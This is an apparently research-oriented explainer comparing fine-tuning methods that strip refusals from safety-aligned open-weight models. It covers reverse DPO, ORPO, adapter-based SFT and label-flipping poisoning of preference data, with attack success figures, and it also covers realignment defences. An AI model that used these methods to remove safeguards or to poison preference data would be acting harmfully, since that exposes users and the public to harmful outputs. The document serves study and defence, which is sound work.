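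$$\text{safety training:} \quad -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,G$$

$$\text{reverse DPO:} \quad +\beta\,\sigma(m)\,G$$

At the start, when $m = 0$, both factors equal 0.5 and the two gradients are exact opposites. Once $m$ changes, their sizes differ, because the safety training gradient shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer, while the reverse DPO gradient shrinks as the refusal becomes less likely. Reverse DPO is therefore a new round of preference training with its own stopping point, and it doesn't retrace the original safety training.

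Yi and colleagues also used a different reference point, the frozen safety-aligned model. The loss therefore measures every change from a model that refuses, and $\beta$ penalises moving away from that model.

### The results

The researchers tested each model on four sets of harmful requests, one of which overlapped with the training data, and had ChatGPT judge the responses. They told ChatGPT not to count responses that agreed to help but offered nothing of substance, which made this a better test than searching for refusal phrases. They also measured general ability with MMLU and with MT-Bench, in which a language model rates answers to conversational questions out of 10.

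| Model and training | Success on requests seen in training | Success on AdvBench | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B, original | 4% | 0.77% | 47.15 | 6.70 |
| SFT on harmful pairs | 98% | 97.88% | 46.54 | 6.33 |
| Reverse DPO | 0% | 0.77% | 46.34 | 6.41 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B, original | 0% | 1.92% | 53.54 | 6.97 |
| SFT on harmful pairs | 78% | 74.42% | 53.45 | 6.83 |
| Reverse DPO | 2% | 9.42% | 49.49 | 1.77 |
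| Baichuan 2-Chat 7B, original | 4% | 3.65% | 52.98 | 5.76 |
| SFT on harmful pairs | 74% | 71.73% | 52.19 | 5.51 |
| Reverse DPO | 76% | 80.38% | 49.93 | 4.91 |
| Baichuan 2-Chat 13B, original | 2% | 4.04% | 56.87 | 6.68 |
| SFT on harmful pairs | 74% | 75.77% | 52.34 | 3.60 |
| Reverse DPO | 56% | 58.85% | 52.39 | 2.96 |

Reverse DPO had no visible effect on refusals in Llama 2-Chat 7B, with an AdvBench rate of 0.77% before and after. The model still refused even the requests it had trained on, so poor generalisation to new requests does not explain the result. SFT on the same harmful answers raised the AdvBench rate to 97.88% and lowered the MMLU score by less than a point.

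Reverse DPO did change the 13B Llama model, mostly for the worse. Its attack success rate on AdvBench rose to 9.42%, but its rates on the other two test sets fell, from 38.71% to 24.87% and from 28.84% to 8.72%. These rates fell because the model had largely lost the ability to give usable answers, not because it had become safer. Its MT-Bench score dropped from 6.97 to 1.77, and in one example in the paper, it answered a request by writing the same sentence twice. The first of the other two sets includes fairly mild questions, such as requests for financial or health advice, and the judge counted a usable answer to a harmless question as a success, which helps explain why the original model scored so high on it.

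The results for Baichuan were different. On the 7B model, reverse DPO beat SFT on all four sets of requests but reduced general ability more. On the 13B model, it was weaker than SFT but still raised the AdvBench rate from about 4% to 59%. The 13B model lost much of its conversational ability under every kind of training the researchers tried. Even SFT on ordinary helpful answers lowered its MT-Bench score to below 4, so the score of 2.96 after reverse DPO is only partly due to that attack. The drop in coding ability is easier to attribute to reverse DPO. The score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 23.78 to 4.88 after reverse DPO, but only to 19.51 after SFT on harmful pairs.

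Baichuan's safeguards were weaker to begin with. Hand-written jailbreak prompts worked well on both Baichuan models and poorly on both Llama models. Fine-tuning on harmless instruction data raised the AdvBench rate of Baichuan 2-Chat 7B from 3.65% to as much as 32.31%, while the rate for Llama 2-Chat 7B stayed below 2%. The study's evidence that reverse DPO works therefore comes from models whose refusals could also be overcome by much milder methods.

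In a side experiment, Yi and colleagues ran the same harmful SFT on the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had never learned to refuse. Its AdvBench rate rose from 38.07% to 80.77%, compared with 97.88% for the attacked chat model, and its MT-Bench score was 3.11, compared with 6.33. The base model had often failed to answer because it could not follow instructions properly. An attacker who starts from the chat model keeps the developer's training in helpfulness, so a successful attack produces a more capable assistant than the model that existed before safety training.

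### A loss that falls while the model still refuses

The form of the DPO loss suggests one possible reason for the failure on Llama, though Yi and colleagues did not test it. As an invented example, suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that a model assigns the following log-probabilities to a harmful answer and a refusal. The values are in nats (natural-log units), so a difference of one nat means that one response is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

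| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the harmful answer | −120 | −110 |
| Log-probability of the refusal | −5 | −25 |
| Margin in favour of the harmful answer | 0 | 3.0 |
| Reverse DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Lead of the refusal over the harmful answer | 115 nats | 85 nats |

The harmful answer has gained 10 nats and the refusal has lost 20, so the margin is

$$m = 0.1 \times [10 - (-20)] = 3.0$$

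and the loss is $-\log\sigma(3.0)$, or about 0.05. By this measure training has nearly finished. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.047, and each further step pushes less than a tenth as hard as the first. Yet the refusal is still 85 nats ahead, which makes it about $10^{37}$ times as likely as the harmful answer. The loss rewards change relative to the reference model, and the reference model began so strongly in favour of refusing that a large change was not enough.

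The SFT loss on the harmful answer, by contrast, is the answer's negative log-probability, which in the same example has fallen only from 120 to 110. Almost all of the loss remains, so training keeps raising the probability of the answer's tokens until they are likely in absolute terms.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, proved exactly how far the DPO loss has to fall before the order of two responses changes. Let $c$ be the lead, in nats, that the reference model gives to the dispreferred response. The trained model ranks the preferred response at least as high as the other if and only if

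$$L_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

This follows from the definition of the margin. When the two responses are equally likely, the preferred one has closed the initial gap of $c$ nats, so $m = \beta c$. In the example, $c$ is 115 and $\beta c$ is 11.5, so the loss would have to fall to about 0.00001. That is nearly 5,000 times lower than a loss of 0.05, which already looks like success.

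In practice DPO seldom gets that far. Chen and colleagues used it to train three models, the largest of which was Llama 2 7B, on a well-known dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The training loss of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model fell steadily, but when its loss on held-out data was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked in the wrong order.

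Yuan, Yu and colleagues call the same effect premature satisfaction. It arises whenever the reference model favours the dispreferred response. Even with the best of the three reference models they examined, this happened in about 45% of the pairs in a common preference dataset. A version of the loss that avoids the effect improved scores on general instruction-following tests by 41.2% on average over ordinary DPO. The effect therefore seems to matter in normal preference training. It should affect reverse DPO far more, because the dispreferred responses in the attack were the model's own refusals, and the reference model would have favoured them in nearly every pair. ORPO has no reference model, so it does not have this stopping point.

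However, the example compares the total probabilities of complete responses, while a model writes one token at a time. A long answer has a low total probability even when every token in it is fairly likely, and whether the model refuses depends mostly on how the response opens. If the refusal's 20 lost nats all came from its first token, the model would almost certainly begin with something else, despite the 85-nat lead. If the loss was spread over the later tokens, or if the model moved to a differently worded refusal, it would still refuse. The arithmetic therefore shows that reverse DPO can come close to satisfying its objective without changing the model's behaviour, but not that this happened to Llama 2.

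Training may also have changed the 7B model too little. Yi and colleagues chose the training settings separately for each model, and those for Llama 2-Chat 7B were the mildest of the four. The final loss would help distinguish the two explanations, since a loss near zero would suggest that the objective was met too early, and one near 0.69 would suggest too little training. The paper's training curves show attack success and MMLU scores but not the loss.

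### The researchers' own explanations

Yi and colleagues point to $\beta$ as a reason for Llama 2's resistance. They used a larger value for Llama 2 than for Baichuan 2, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference. This agrees with the theorem, in which a larger $\beta$ means that the loss must fall further before the ranking changes. But they tuned $\beta$ for each model, so the larger value may be as much a result of Llama 2's resistance as a cause of it. Lowering $\beta$ also has risks. One combination of settings they tried on the 13B Llama model made the calculations break down and gave no result.

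Their second explanation is that the harmful answers were less unlikely to begin with in some models than in others. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. Baichuan 2-Chat 7B had a much lower perplexity on the harmful answers than the other three models did. In the example above, this corresponds to the harmful answer starting with a probability closer to the refusal's, which leaves a smaller gap for training to close. This explanation fits the 7B model, on which reverse DPO worked best, but not the 13B Baichuan model, which lost most of its refusals even though its perplexity on the harmful answers was about as high as the Llama models'.

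The researchers also measured which layers had the largest gradients when the models processed harmful answers. In Llama 2 these were the early transformer layers, and in Baichuan 2 the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers for the rest of the network to process. They suggest that Llama's safety training changed how the model analyses a request, while Baichuan's mainly strengthened or suppressed particular words, and that the change in Llama is harder to undo. This explanation is speculative, and they call the analysis preliminary. Gradients are largest where a small change would have the most immediate effect, which need not be where refusal is stored. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* gives a further reason for caution, because attacks in its experiments still worked when the layers that seemed to matter were frozen.

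### When both responses become less likely

None of this explains the broken output of the 13B models. After reverse DPO, Baichuan 2-Chat 13B responded to a request for a social-media thread of false claims about vaccines with the single word "pure". The response is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, and nothing in the DPO loss prevents it.

If the log-probability of the harmful answer in the earlier example instead falls from −120 to −130, and that of the refusal from −5 to −45, the margin is still $0.1 \times [-10 - (-40)] = 3.0$ and the loss is still 0.05. But the harmful answer has become less likely, although the training was meant to make it more likely. Because probabilities add up to one, the probability that both responses lose must go to other responses outside the pair.

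Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses even as training reduces the loss. It is common in ordinary preference training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both preferred and dispreferred responses fell on held-out data after DPO.

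Razin and colleagues produced the effect in about the simplest setting possible, with one prompt and responses of a single token. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. Their explanation depends on how a language model scores tokens. It summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and multiplies that list by another one, $W_z$, which it stores for each token $z$. Training on a pair of single tokens moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. The log-probability of any other token $z$ then changes at a rate that depends on

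$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-} \rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. "No" and "Never" have similar lists because they mean similar things. Subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, and the remainder can point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

For longer responses, similarity between the two again predicts the damage. The researchers measure it with a score that they call CHES, the centred hidden embedding similarity:

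$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

Here $H^+$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the preferred response, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the dispreferred one. They grouped the pairs in a large preference dataset by this score and trained on each group separately. The likelihood of the preferred responses fell further in groups with higher scores, and rose, as intended, in the groups with the lowest scores.

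The effect can remove safeguards by accident. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more often. They had each model write two responses to every harmful prompt and labelled refusals as better than answers. Both models already refused most of the time, so in more than 70% of pairs both responses were refusals, and training taught the model to prefer one over the other. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, as training moved probability from refusals to harmful answers. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar prevented the fall. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering the pairs did.

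The evidence only partly supports displacement as an explanation for the Llama 2 results. Every pair in reverse DPO contains one refusal and one harmful answer. Razin and colleagues found that such mixed pairs tend to have lower similarity scores and are less likely to cause displacement than pairs of two refusals or two answers. Displacement also doesn't explain the results for Llama 2-Chat 7B well, since that model kept refusing and retained its general abilities. It explains the 13B models better, because their strange output would be expected if probability had moved to responses outside the pairs. Yi and colleagues observed that reverse DPO often either failed to change the more firmly aligned models or left them producing invalid responses. They did not measure the probabilities, so displacement remains a guess here too.

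Newer work shows that DPO is not always a weak attack. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reports that DPO on a handful of harmless preference pairs can weaken refusals in both open-weight and proprietary models, including when the training uses LoRA. The result also weakens the case for screening customers' training data only for harmful content, because these pairs contain none.

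### Flipped labels in a developer's own training

An attacker who has the weights can reverse every preference label, while someone who works on a developer's preference data may be able to reverse only some of them. Developers often collect preferences from outside annotators, who read two responses and mark the better one. A dishonest annotator could mark the worse one instead. The responses would be unchanged, so a search for harmful text would not distinguish the altered pairs from the rest.

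A single false label swaps the two responses in a pair, which changes the factor in front of $G$ in the gradient given earlier from $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ to $+\beta\sigma(m)$. Since $\sigma(m) + \sigma(-m) = 1$, the difference is $\beta G$ whatever the margin. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies the simplified case of log-linear DPO, in which the attacker knows the features that the model uses to compare responses. Choosing which labels to flip then means finding a small number of fixed quantities that add up to a target. The paper also gives two conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed.

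How many flips an attacker needs is the subject of Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. Their main theorems concern a reward model that scores a response by adding up $n$ features of it, with a trained weight for each. There are $N$ comparisons. For each one, take the features of the first response minus those of the second, and put these differences side by side as the columns of a matrix $\Phi$. Let $\theta_O$ be the list of original labels, with 1 where the first response is better and 0 where the second is, and let $\theta_A$ be a list of labels that would produce the reward model the attacker wants. The cheapest change $\zeta$ to the labels with the same effect is the solution of

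$$\min_{\zeta}\ \lVert \zeta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi(\theta_A - \theta_O), \quad -\theta_O \le \zeta \le 1 - \theta_O$$

The first condition requires the new labels to have the same total effect on the features as the attacker's original plan. The second keeps every label between 0 and 1. Computers can solve problems of this form efficiently.

A small invented example shows how flipping fewer labels can have the same effect. Suppose that the only feature is how firmly a response refuses, and that there are four comparisons. In each, the annotators preferred the firmer refusal, which was firmer by 1 point in the first three comparisons and by 3 points in the fourth, so $\Phi = (1, 1, 1, 3)$. Flipping the first three labels changes the total by 3. Flipping only the fourth also changes it by 3 and leads to the same trained reward model, with one flip instead of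 three.

Kusaka and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the cost. Let $P$ be the projection that keeps only the part of a label change that the features can detect. When cost means the total amount of label change, the attacker has to pay at least

$$\frac{\lVert P(\theta_A - \theta_O) \rVert_2^2}{\lVert P(\theta_A - \theta_O) \rVert_\infty}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries, and the denominator is the largest absolute value among them. In the small case, the ratio is $0.75/0.75 = 1$, matching the one flip needed. When there are many more comparisons than features, most possible label changes have no detectable effect, so a wasteful plan can often be cut to far fewer flips. Adding features either increases the number of flips the attack needs or leaves it unchanged.

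The share of labels an attacker must alter depends on the attacker's goal and the data, so these results do not give a general figure such as 1%. They assume that the attacker can adjust the probability of each label by any amount, and that the developer's training finds the best possible reward model. The bounds apply most directly when the features stay fixed. DPO trains the whole model, including the features, so the theory gives only a cautious lower bound for it, which real attacks may not reach.

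Kusaka and colleagues therefore tried the method on three language models trained with DPO. They began with an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model write longer responses. On a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, their method cut the number of flips by 20% to 30%, to between 3.5% and 4% of the labels, but it also weakened the attack. One model's responses grew by 27%, compared with 55% under the original attack. The method cut flips by 8% to 13% on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons and did not reduce them on a dataset of 3,820, which had fewer comparisons than some of the models had features. Making responses longer is a harmless goal, and the experiments give no estimate of how many flips it would take to remove refusals.

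A developer can check the labels, limit how many come from any one person and test the finished model. Automatic defences are less well established, and Kusaka and colleagues cite two earlier studies which found that existing ones gave limited protection against flipped labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) considers a defender who has only the possibly altered dataset and an upper limit on the number of flips, with no labels known to be correct. The defender must train a model close to the one that the unaltered data would have produced.

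## Six fine-tuning methods compared on four models

Yi and colleagues tested reverse DPO on models from 2023. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, attacked four newer safety-aligned models with six fine-tuning methods, then used the same methods to try to restore the refusals. ORPO was the strongest attack on average and reverse DPO one of the weakest. DPO was often the best method for restoring safety, but it failed after the most common kind of attack.

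The models were the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, GLM-4 9B from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Gemma 2 9B from Google DeepMind. All four came out in 2024, and newer open-weight models now outperform them. The researchers assembled harmful questions and paired each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The SFT attacks trained the models on the harmful answers alone. The DPO and ORPO attacks used both responses, with the preference labels reversed so that the harmful answer was marked as preferred.

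The test set had 1,900 questions from four public benchmarks, in ten categories that ranged from malware to financial advice. Three models (Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o mini) judged by majority vote whether each response was safe. The paper calls the share of unsafe responses the unsafety score, which is close to an attack success rate. The judges agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 84% of a 200-response sample, so a gap of a few hundredths between two methods means little. Unlike StrongREJECT, the judges did not rate how specific or useful a harmful answer was.

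### What the six methods change

Four of the six methods, LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3, are types of adapter, and Zhang and colleagues trained all four with SFT. The other two, DPO and ORPO, are training objectives, and the researchers used each to train a LoRA adapter of the same rank as in the SFT runs. In the paper's results, "LoRA" therefore means SFT with a LoRA adapter, and "DPO" means reverse DPO with a LoRA adapter.

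QLoRA is LoRA with the frozen weights stored at four bits each. AdaLoRA splits each LoRA update into separate components and drops the least useful ones during training, so the important matrices end up with a higher rank than the rest. IA3 learns a multiplier for each number in certain internal activations instead of adding matrices.

IA3 is the most limited of the four. It can only strengthen or weaken each activation the model already computes, while even a rank-1 LoRA update is less restricted.

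### Results by model

| Attack | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | GLM-4 | Gemma 2 | Average unsafety | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 74.66 |
| SFT with LoRA | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 68.50 |
| SFT with QLoRA | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 69.87 |
| SFT with AdaLoRA | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 73.95 |
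| SFT with IA3 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 74.35 |
| Reverse DPO with LoRA | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 75.69 |
| ORPO with LoRA | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 73.61 |
| Full-parameter SFT | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.71 | not reported |

ORPO ranked first because of its result on Gemma 2, where it scored 0.80 and no SFT attack through an adapter scored above 0.11. On the other three models, SFT with LoRA averaged 0.76 and ORPO 0.74, a difference too small to matter. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the attacks with a smaller public set of harmful examples. With this set, ORPO raised Gemma 2's score from 0.02 to 0.54, and no other adapter attack worked on that model.

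The original models differed greatly in how often they gave unsafe answers, but after successful attacks their rates were similar. The attacked models also tended to be unsafe in the same categories, regardless of the model or attack method. This pattern changed when the training data changed, so it probably reflects the data more than the model's original safeguards.

The benchmark score averages tests of general knowledge, school mathematics, reading comprehension and everyday physical reasoning. SFT with LoRA lowered it by about six points. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this drop to Llama 3.1, which often stopped following the required answer format. On the reading test, 21.62% of its answers were in the wrong format and caused scoring errors, so the model may have lost less ability than its scores suggest. But GLM-4's average fell by the same 8.7 points as Llama's, and the paper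 reports no formatting problem for GLM-4.

DPO appears to have improved the models slightly, raising their overall average from 74.66 to 75.69. The researchers suggest that an attack may restore abilities that safety training had restricted, but chance is a simpler explanation. Every score on the mathematics test is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that the test used only 64 questions. If so, Mistral's rise from 50.0 to 62.5 on that test after DPO came from eight more correct answers, and it accounts for about three quarters of the rise in the overall average. DPO also changed the behaviour of some models very little, which would naturally preserve their abilities.

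### How well DPO worked

The paper is inconsistent about how well DPO works as an attack. One passage places it in a "second tier" with LoRA, QLoRA and AdaLoRA, and the appendix gives that group a range of 0.48 to 0.59. Another passage calls DPO largely ineffective, regardless of the amount of training data. DPO's average over the four models is 0.42, below the stated range. Its average without Gemma 2 is 0.48, which may be the source of the lower bound, but the upper bound, LoRA's 0.59, includes Gemma 2.

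The right account depends on the model. "Largely ineffective" describes DPO's effect on Llama 3.1 and Mistral, whose scores rose by only 0.06 and 0.07. GLM-4 is in between, with a rise from 0.25 to 0.43. DPO had a clear effect on it but did worse than every other attack except IA3. On Gemma 2, DPO was second only to ORPO among the adapter attacks, although most of the model's responses were still safe.

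This complicates the pattern that Yi and colleagues found, in which reverse DPO worked on weakly aligned models and failed on firmly aligned ones. Gemma 2 had the strongest safeguards of the four models, and DPO raised its unsafety score the most. DPO also did not damage general ability in these models, but it did in the 13-billion-parameter models that Yi and colleagues attacked. The attack in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (May 2026) needed very little data, which also suggests that DPO is not inherently weak.

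### Why ORPO succeeded

Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced ORPO in 2024. Its loss adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}}(y^+) + \lambda\left[-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y^+)}{\text{odds}(y^-)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

In an attack, $y^+$ is the harmful answer and $y^-$ the refusal. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the preference term counts. $P(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to a response. In the usual version of ORPO it is a kind of average over the tokens, so that a long response doesn't score low merely because it is long. (Zhang and colleagues print the formula without the inner logarithm, probably by mistake. The preference term could then never exceed 0.69, even for a model that almost always refused.)

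If $r$ is the ratio of the two odds, the preference term simplifies to

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

Suppose that $P$ is 0.3 for the harmful answer and 0.9 for the refusal. The odds are about 0.43 and 9, so $r$ is 1/21 and the preference term is $\log 22$, or about 3.1. The term falls to 0.69 when the two responses are equally likely, and to 0.05 when their probabilities are swapped. The DPO loss can approach zero while the refusal is still much more likely than the harmful answer, but ORPO has no reference model, so its preference term stays large until the harmful answer becomes the more likely of the two.

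Zhang and colleagues attribute ORPO's success mainly to its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term. They argue that the preference term suppresses the refusal while the SFT term teaches the model the words of a harmful answer. DPO has no SFT term, so it may make a model less likely to refuse without making it likely to comply. This explanation is plausible given likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues had countered by adding an SFT term to DPO.

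The researchers support this account by applying the logit lens to Gemma 2 as it processed a single violent request. This technique converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the tokens the model would favour if that layer were the last. In the original model, the later layers favoured words of apology, and SFT with LoRA left this mostly unchanged. After DPO, they favoured words of hesitation such as "not" and "sure" instead. After ORPO, words related to the harmful answer appeared from layer 30 onwards. The researchers conclude that ORPO fundamentally changes how the model processes such a request, but one request is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

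ORPO differs from DPO in having an SFT term and in having no reference model, and either difference could explain the gap between them. No experiment in the paper isolates the effect of the SFT term, which would require testing ORPO without it or DPO with it.

On Llama 3.1, Mistral and GLM-4, SFT alone worked about as well as ORPO, so the supervised term could account for all of ORPO's success on those models. On Gemma 2, SFT through the same kind of adapter reached only 0.09, so the supervised term alone cannot explain ORPO's success there. DPO reached 0.23 on that model, so a preference term that depends on a reference model was not enough either. ORPO's success on Gemma 2 must come from the combination of its two terms, from the absence of a reference model, or from both.

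The comparison between DPO and ORPO is more reliable than either method's comparison with SFT, because the DPO and ORPO runs shared a learning rate and the SFT runs used a higher one. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights.

### Full-parameter SFT

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues add full-parameter SFT to the comparison to test whether ORPO did well because of its objective or because of the number of weights it could change. ORPO averaged 0.75 while training under 1% of the weights, compared with 0.71 for full-parameter SFT, which trained all of them. They conclude that the objective is the key factor.

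This conclusion rests on Gemma 2, where ORPO scored 0.80 and full-parameter SFT 0.51. On the other three models, full-parameter SFT averaged slightly higher than ORPO (0.78 against 0.74), and it led by 0.11 on GLM-4. The number of trainable weights also seems to have mattered on Gemma 2, where SFT scored 0.09 with a LoRA adapter and 0.51 with full-parameter training. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between LoRA and full-parameter training on average, but they searched for the strongest version of each attack. Zhang and colleagues kept most of their training software's default settings, so a better-tuned adapter might have narrowed the gap on Gemma 2.

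The study did not test full-parameter versions of DPO or ORPO. It is therefore unclear whether reverse DPO was weak because of its objective alone or partly because it trained only an adapter, and whether ORPO would be stronger if it could change every weight. The study also reports no benchmark scores for the models attacked with full-parameter SFT, so their loss of ability cannot be compared with that of the models attacked with ORPO.

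### An earlier comparison of adapters

Gong, Ran and colleagues covered the choice of adapter more thoroughly in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They compared full-parameter SFT with six types of adapter, also trained with SFT. They attacked Llama 2-Chat 7B and an earlier version of Mistral 7B, as well as Beaver 7B, a research model whose safety training had used only reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ran each attack three times and measured success on 50 StrongREJECT questions, with a classifier as the judge.

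Llama 2 answered 2% of the questions before the attacks. Its results show how much the ranking of methods depends on the training data. Each training set had 100 harmful examples.

| SFT attack on Llama 2-Chat 7B | Share of weights trained | Success with one training set | Success with another training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter | 100% | 87% | 61% |
| LoRA | 0.49% | 88% | 75% |
| AdaLoRA | 0.093% | 88% | 49% |
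| IA3 | 0.009% | 72% | 13% |

LoRA matched full-parameter training with one dataset and beat it with the other. The other three adapter types did worse than LoRA with both datasets. On Beaver and Mistral, full-parameter training and LoRA again gave similar results. These results suggest that an attacker loses little by training only an adapter, and that Gemma 2's resistance to SFT with LoRA looks like an exception.

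The two studies' results for IA3 seem to conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that it had little effect, but Gong and colleagues used it to raise Llama 2's attack success rate from 2% to 72%. Part of the difference is due to the training data, since IA3 worked much less well with the training set in the last column, the public set that Zhang and colleagues used for their repeat. Training settings probably explain some of the rest, because Gong and colleagues chose them separately for each method and model.

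They also varied the settings and found that a poor choice could make even the strongest methods fail. Some LoRA and AdaLoRA runs damaged Llama 2 so badly that its attack success rate fell to almost zero. A low score in either study may therefore reflect poor settings more than a weak method. This applies to DPO as well, since Zhang and colleagues did not tune it for each model. Gong and colleagues did not test any preference-based attack, so their results don't show whether DPO would do better with other settings.

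### Restoring safety after an attack

If a company suspects that an open-weight model modified by someone else no longer refuses harmful requests, it can train the model again on safe responses, which Zhang and colleagues call realignment. They tested this on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with samples from two public preference datasets, safe-rlhf and hh-rlhf. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with safe-rlhf. A negative number in the middle columns means the model became safer.

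| Attack | Unsafety after the attack | Change after SFT with LoRA | Change after ORPO | Change after DPO | Change in benchmark score after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with LoRA | 0.74 | −0.31 | −0.32 | 0.00 | −11.85 |
| SFT with QLoRA | 0.68 | −0.26 | −0.28 | +0.02 | −3.98 |
| SFT with AdaLoRA | 0.76 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.76 | −9.85 |
| SFT with IA3 | 0.52 | −0.09 | −0.15 | −0.52 | −8.45 |
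| Reverse DPO | 0.41 | +0.05 | −0.02 | −0.37 | −4.28 |
| ORPO | 0.76 | −0.34 | −0.38 | −0.76 | −8.74 |

DPO worked far better than the alternatives after four of the six attacks, bringing the unsafety score close to zero, well below the original model's 0.35. In those cases the average benchmark score fell by 4 to 10 points, more than the "slight" drop mentioned in the paper's summary. A score near zero might also mean that the model had begun to refuse harmless requests, which the study did not measure, or to give unusable answers.

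After SFT with LoRA or QLoRA, however, DPO did not improve safety, and after LoRA it also lowered benchmark performance by nearly 12 points. Zhang and colleagues report this exception but do not explain it. The exception matters in practice because LoRA is the most common type of adapter and a defender usually won't know how a model was attacked.

DPO's lead also depended on the data. With hh-rlhf, DPO lowered the score of the ORPO-attacked Llama by only 0.11, while SFT with LoRA lowered it by 0.27. With safe-rlhf, DPO lowered the score of the ORPO-attacked Gemma 2 by 0.39, barely more than the 0.36 from either ORPO or SFT with LoRA. Gemma 2 still gave unsafe answers about 40% of the time, compared with 2% before the attack.

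The researchers point to the training pairs to explain why DPO restores safety better than it removes it. In an attack, the dispreferred responses are similarly worded refusals and the preferred ones are specific answers. A model can learn effectively from these pairs by copying the answers word by word, which favours SFT and ORPO. In a safety dataset, the preferred response only has to be less harmful than the other one, and it may be a warning, advice or a partial answer. A model that copies such responses may learn their wording without learning what makes them safer. DPO trains on the difference between the two responses, so what the model learns may carry over better to new requests.

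The reference model may matter too. In an attack, DPO starts from a model that strongly favours its own refusals, so it has a large gap in probability to close. When a defender uses DPO, the reference is the attacked model, and the two responses in a safety dataset may be much closer in probability. Zhang and colleagues did not measure these gaps, so this is only a possibility. A fair test would use DPO on the same pairs in both directions, but the only experiment that reused the attack's pairs with the labels swapped back used ORPO.

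### When safety training makes a model less safe

Most of the attacks had barely affected Gemma 2, but the researchers realigned those versions of the model as well. ORPO on safe-rlhf raised their unsafety scores by 0.19 to 0.40. After the IA3 attack, for example, Gemma 2 was as safe as the original, with a score of 0.02, and realignment raised the score to about 0.42. SFT with LoRA or QLoRA also made these models less safe, while DPO left their scores almost unchanged.

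Gong and colleagues found something similar in Llama 2. The model answered 10% of the harmful questions after harmless training on mathematics, and more than 60% after further SFT on 1,000 requests paired with responses labelled safe. A likely reason is that the safe responses in these datasets are often not refusals, so a model that already refuses firmly can learn from them to answer instead. A defender should therefore test a suspect model before retraining it, since training on data labelled safe can do more damage than a failed attack.

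For models that had lost their refusals, Gong and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need safe responses at all. It compares how the attacked model and the original represent the same harmful requests, and trains the attacked model to reduce the difference:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\left(e_i,\, e_i^{\text{orig}}\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the attacked model's internal representation of request $i$, $e_i^{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's, and $d$ measures how far apart they are. With 50 requests, this lowered the attack success rate of a LoRA-attacked Llama 2 from 86% to 26%. SFT on 1,000 safe responses lowered it only to 66%. In two tests on Beaver, the repaired model answered 21% and 23% of the harmful questions, compared with 40% for the original model. But the method did worse than SFT on Mistral, which had answered 64% of the harmful questions before any attack. It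 also requires a copy of the original model, which a fine-tuning service would have but someone who downloads a model of unknown origin might not.

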